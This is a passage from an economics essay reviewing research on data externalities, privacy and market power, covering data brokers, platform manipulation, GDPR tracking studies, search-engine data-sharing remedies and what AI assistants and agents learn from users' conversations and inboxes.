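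Other models give more favourable results for total surplus. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies one user, several platforms and a company that buys data from the platforms. Ali Makhdoumi and Azarakhsh Malekian worked on both this paper and *Too Much Data*. In this model, total surplus rises with the number of participating platforms. The user can join all of them at once, so an additional platform gives her another service without dividing a network. Because she is the only user, her data reveals nothing about other people.

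The user may not share in the gain. Each platform adds noise to her data before selling it, and takes her willingness to join into account when choosing how much to add. If the buyer values data highly and the user cares about privacy, she may be no better off than if she had joined no platform. The buyer gains because each platform's data adds less once the buyer has data from the others, and it pays each platform only for what its data adds. Fallah and colleagues find that banning the sale of data is best for the user only if every platform can cover its costs without selling it. Otherwise the ban drives some platforms out of the market, and requiring a minimum amount of noise is better for her.

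Payments to users may stay low even when several companies want the same data. In *Competing Data Intermediaries*, Ichihashi explains that this happens because people can sell the same data more than once. Suppose a retailer would pay $10 for a consumer's data, and its use of the data would do her $3 worth of harm. If she could sell to only one data broker, rival brokers would bid the price up to $10. But if she has already sold to one broker, selling to a second does her no further harm, so she will accept any payment. Two brokers with identical data would then undercut each other until the retailer paid nothing. A second broker foresees this and doesn't bid, so the first pays her $3 and keeps $7, just as a monopolist would.

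Competition works better in Ichihashi's model when the retailer's use of the data benefits the consumer. If that use is worth $3 to her, a monopoly broker would charge her $3 to pass the data on, but competition eliminates the fee. Competition also works if brokers can pay her on the condition that she sells to nobody else, since her data is then like an ordinary good. But a web service usually can't check what its users have given to other companies.

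A market may also not stay competitive. In Cong and Mayer's model, two platforms compete over two periods. They set low prices at first to attract users and collect data, then use the data to improve their services. A platform that begins with more users or better data processing pulls further ahead and can charge more later, even though users can switch at no cost. Each user ignores her own small contribution to that lead. If one platform is much stronger, the result can be too much data collection and high prices. Evenly matched platforms tend to collect too little data, because users also ignore the improvements that their data brings to others.

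The case for forced data sharing depends partly on whether the data already exists. In Rhodes and Zhou's model it does, so sharing it only makes firms compete harder. In Cong and Mayer's, a platform that must share its data has less reason to collect any, so it raises its initial prices and later services improve less. If platforms can trade data voluntarily instead, the stronger one buys from the weaker one and increases its lead. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's argument about privacy might welcome forced sharing because platforms would collect less, but it would also give each person's data to more companies.

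### Products that look better than they are

In all these models, consumers know what a product is worth to them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, which develops the essay's argument about manipulation. A user tries products that a platform offers her and gradually learns whether each is good or bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults stay hidden for a time. A mobile game, for example, may let players win early and later press them to pay. The platform can tell from similar users' data which products are glossy. The user knows that glossy products exist but does not realise that the platform can identify them, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer. Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. She will pay 0.50 for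 a glossy product at first and close to 0.67 later, because she has seen no bad news about it, although it is worth nothing. A product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good, but the platform may still prefer the glossy one because no bad news will interrupt its sales. If gloss fades quickly, the platform does better by offering her good products, and its data helps her. When gloss lasts, a second platform would not necessarily protect her, because an honest offer looks no better to her than a glossy one and both platforms can profit from the same mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless suggest helping new platforms to enter if they can credibly commit to different data and pricing policies, but they cannot test this remedy in their model, which has only one platform.

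## Experiments, market records and the conduct of AI companies

Acemoglu's argument about privacy depends on two quantities that he does not measure: how much people value privacy, and how much companies learn about people who share nothing. The student experiment he cites for the opposing view concerns how much people value privacy. In 2014, organisers at MIT offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 took part. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, asked these students for their friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students a pizza to share. The pizza made students much more willing to give genuine addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

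The addresses belonged to the students' friends, so the low price the students accepted does not show what the friends would have asked for, and it is not good evidence that people care little about privacy. Even if the students had been selling their own addresses, a low price would fit Acemoglu's account, since a student's address is easy to get from somebody else.

Another part of the experiment concerned the students' own privacy. They chose between digital wallets that differed in who could see their transactions, and changing the order of the list changed which wallet they picked. Their choices are therefore poor evidence that they valued privacy either highly or little.

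### What companies learn about people who hold back

On the second quantity, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied how well a person's Twitter posts could be predicted from those of her contacts. They estimated that the contacts' posts alone offer about 95% of the predictive accuracy available when her own are included, and that posts from eight or nine contacts can predict hers as well as her own past posts can. These estimates are upper limits on what any method could achieve, and they concern the words people write rather than their willingness to pay for a service. Still, they suggest that the high correlations in the two-user examples are plausible for people who know each other.

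Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and led many websites to ask visitors for consent to tracking. This let economists study what happens to everyone else when some people opt out of tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that tracks visitors across online travel sites and predicts who will buy. They compared sites subject to the law with similar sites elsewhere, before and after it took effect. The company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for about 8% longer.

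Their explanation is that many privacy-minded people had protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. These deletions made one person look like several new visitors with short histories. When those people opted out instead, the false histories disappeared and the records of everyone else became clearer. Advertisers also paid more for the average remaining consumer, which offset most of the company's loss.

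One person's choice therefore changed other people's exposure, but in the opposite direction from the examples in *Too Much Data*, where a user who withholds her data protects people who resemble her. In the travel records, the people who opted out had been supplying misleading data, and withdrawing it made the remaining consumers easier to follow. The study establishes that data externalities occur in a real market, and that a right to refuse can make them worse for people who don't use it. It does not measure whether the remaining consumers were harmed, or show how well the company could have predicted the behavior of those who left.

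### Search engines

The evidence on competition is more direct, and much of it comes from search engines, where regulators have argued for years about whether Google owes its position to data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. (Microsoft supplied data from its search engine, Bing, and one of the team has done litigation consulting for Google.)

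One group had to choose a default search engine. Only 1.2% of the Google users in it picked Bing, so the effort of switching explains little of Google's share. Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered $10 agreed. After the two weeks, these people had to choose again without payment, and 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

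A third group received $10 to change their default search engine for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterward. Two months later, 46% of the Google users who had accepted the offer were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

To estimate how extra data would affect Bing, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. By this estimate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They then included this improvement in a model of users' choices, alongside other remedies.

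| Remedy | Google's share of US desktop search | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in the Chrome browser | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Google's click and search data shared with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Data sharing has almost no effect in this model because people who never open Bing don't notice that it has improved, and those who use it don't seem to care much. When the extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated the results as worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The true fall could have been as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, but data sharing still has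 only a minor effect when they assume the strongest response their estimates allow.

A field experiment in China seems to show the opposite. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a technology company whose app completes searches as people type, using suggestions from both the leading search engine and its own records. For 108 days, the company cut off the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen part of a group of more than 2.3 million users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks and about half that by the end. Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own data, which had built up more slowly while the company relied on the leader.

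The two results conflict less than they appear to. Bing's estimated gain of 1.3 percentage points is a rise of about 5.5% in its click rate, close to the size of the Chinese company's loss, although the clicks are of different kinds. In both cases the leader's data makes a rival's product somewhat better. Allcott and colleagues also ask whether the improvement would win customers, which the Chinese experiment did not test. But Lei and colleagues found that a 10% rise in clicks on suggestions raises clicks on the top search result by only 1.85%, so the effect weakens even within the app.

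The companies receiving the data also differ. Bing already has a great deal of data, and each further search adds less as searches accumulate. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from one search for a term to 5,000 raises the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, so an entrant with almost no records should gain far more than Bing. The Chinese company also received finished suggestions that the leader had already processed, whereas Bing would receive raw records. A new search engine may therefore need the leader's data to become usable at all, but still fail to attract users after receiving it.

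The US order that Google share search data with rivals is under appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that in May the judge refused for the time being to pause the order because sharing was "still months away". Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The European Union has gone further. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a decision that gives rival search engines and AI chatbots daily search records for five years at prices based on cost, without the filter Google wanted, which would have removed most unique queries. Small rivals have most to learn from rare searches, but these are also the most likely to identify the person who typed them, so this remedy for the harm to competition that Acemoglu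 describes may add to the harm to privacy.

None of this tests his model of unfair competition, because search is free to users and in both studies data only improves the product.

### What assistants learn from conversations

A company that offers an AI assistant is a platform in Acemoglu's sense, and it collects more revealing material than a search engine does. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, where they could. Anthropic adopted this practice in August 2025, when it asked users of its assistant, Claude, to accept or refuse training, with the switch already set to accept. If users accept, it keeps their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days.

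Business customers usually get the opposite default. One likely reason is that an employer, a little like the data union that Galperti and colleagues propose, bargains for its whole staff and considers what each employee's conversations reveal about the rest of the firm. A consumer bargains alone, and her conversations are such a small part of the training data that withholding them hardly changes the assistant she uses.

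Whether a user's consent to training on her conversations harms anyone else depends on what the company learns. Suppose she corrects the assistant's mistakes in a spreadsheet formula. A model trained on the exchange may become better at spreadsheets, which benefits other users, but the company learns nothing about them. Acemoglu allows for this wider benefit in *Harms of AI*, and it may be most of what companies want from conversations. It is a data externality only in a loose sense, because the model gains skill rather than knowledge of a person.

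But general knowledge can also make it easier to infer facts about a person. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them guess facts such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains of waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The model could place the commuter there because other people had written about Melbourne's traffic.

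Other people's writing made the commuter's remark revealing, but the company learned nothing about the commuter until the remark appeared. This is closer to *Digital Hermits* than to *Too Much Data*, because it remains hard to infer much about someone who tells an assistant nothing, even if everyone else has shared personal information with it. The models had also learned these patterns mostly from public text. Conversations with assistants may improve the guesses, particularly on subjects people discuss nowhere else, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

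The inferences matter more when the company has a use for them. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements to show them, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. A user who asks about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta learns about her from her own words, which raises an ordinary privacy question. There is also a data externality if Meta uses her words to predict what other people will buy.

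People can also extract personal data more directly, by querying a model until it repeats its training text. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word, some with people's contact details. If a company trains on a conversation in which a user describes a friend's illness, the friend bears some of that risk without having used the assistant.

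### Agents with access to an inbox

Personal agents routinely take in other people's data. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA (2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's rival agent, within a month and a half.

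Much of an inbox is other people's writing. If a woman emails her brother about her divorce and he has connected his account to an agent, the agent may read her message while looking for a flight confirmation. Only he agreed to this, and she probably doesn't know about it. Her only protection is to stop writing to him. Apps that copied their users' address books raised a similar problem, but an email reveals far more than a phone number.

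How much the company learns depends on what it does with the letter after the agent has found the flight. If it deletes the letter without training on it or adding it to a profile, the leaked information about the sister is close to nothing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would not train on raw content from services its users connect, such as Google Drive, though it might if the user copied the material into a conversation. This exception is large because people often paste in a message to ask how to answer it.

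This should be the easiest to regulate of the data externalities an assistant can create. The affected person is identifiable, and a rule could stop companies from using her messages for anything but the task at hand. The guesses in *Beyond Memorization* are much harder to regulate this way, because there is no particular record to delete.

### Whether user data keeps rivals out

In *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer argue that generative AI undercuts the claim that data protects large platforms from competition. If large stores of user data were decisive, Google, Meta and Amazon should have dominated the new market from the start. Instead OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT, though it had no search engine, social network or online shop and had trained its models largely on text that others could also gather. The example is a good one, even though Manne and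 Auer both signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports Google in its appeal.

Chinese models with downloadable weights have since strengthened it. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies adopting them. The committee chairs see a security risk. A company can run such a model on its own machines, so the developer need not receive anything the company's customers type. The developers have users in China, but they lack the stream of American conversations that OpenAI and Google receive, and they have still built models that American companies want.

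Consumer use is still concentrated in a few services. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These numbers don't show that data made the firms large. Gemini's growth is some evidence against the idea that the leader's store of conversations shuts out rivals, because Google started well behind ChatGPT. But Google could promote its assistant through Android, Chrome and its search page. If people judge assistants as they judge search engines, mostly without having tried the alternative, that exposure could help a firm more than a large archive of chats.

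Manne and Auer's example concerns the data a firm needs to enter the market, but data may matter more after entry. An assistant that remembers a user's projects, family and health is more useful to her than one that knows nothing about her, even if the second has a slightly better model. This advantage comes from her own history and would exist even if the company learned nothing from other users' data. The company's position is close to that of the informed firm in Acemoglu's model. A right to move her history to another company would help, although some of that history would be about her family.

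Web indexes could also matter, because assistants look things up on the web and Google has the largest index of it. In the 2025 ruling reported by Fortune (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found that the size of Google's index gives it an advantage over small search engines and "emerging companies in the GenAI space". An index mostly records web pages rather than users, so giving rivals access to it raises fewer privacy problems than sharing users' searches.

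Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give a broader account of why the market could become concentrated despite fierce competition today. Training a leading model requires enormous spending on computing power, data and skilled staff, but serving each customer afterwards costs much less, which favours firms with many customers. They also worry about companies that control several stages of the business, such as a cloud provider that develops its own models and sells computing power to competing developers. Data contributes to concentration, but a rival that received all of it would still have to pay for computing power.

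Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what happens if AI suppliers gain market power. Businesses that replace workers with AI may pay so much for it that little of the saving reaches their customers, while the displaced workers earn less elsewhere. This harm comes from the price of AI, so it would be the same if the supplier held no personal data and got its market power from chips or a default setting.
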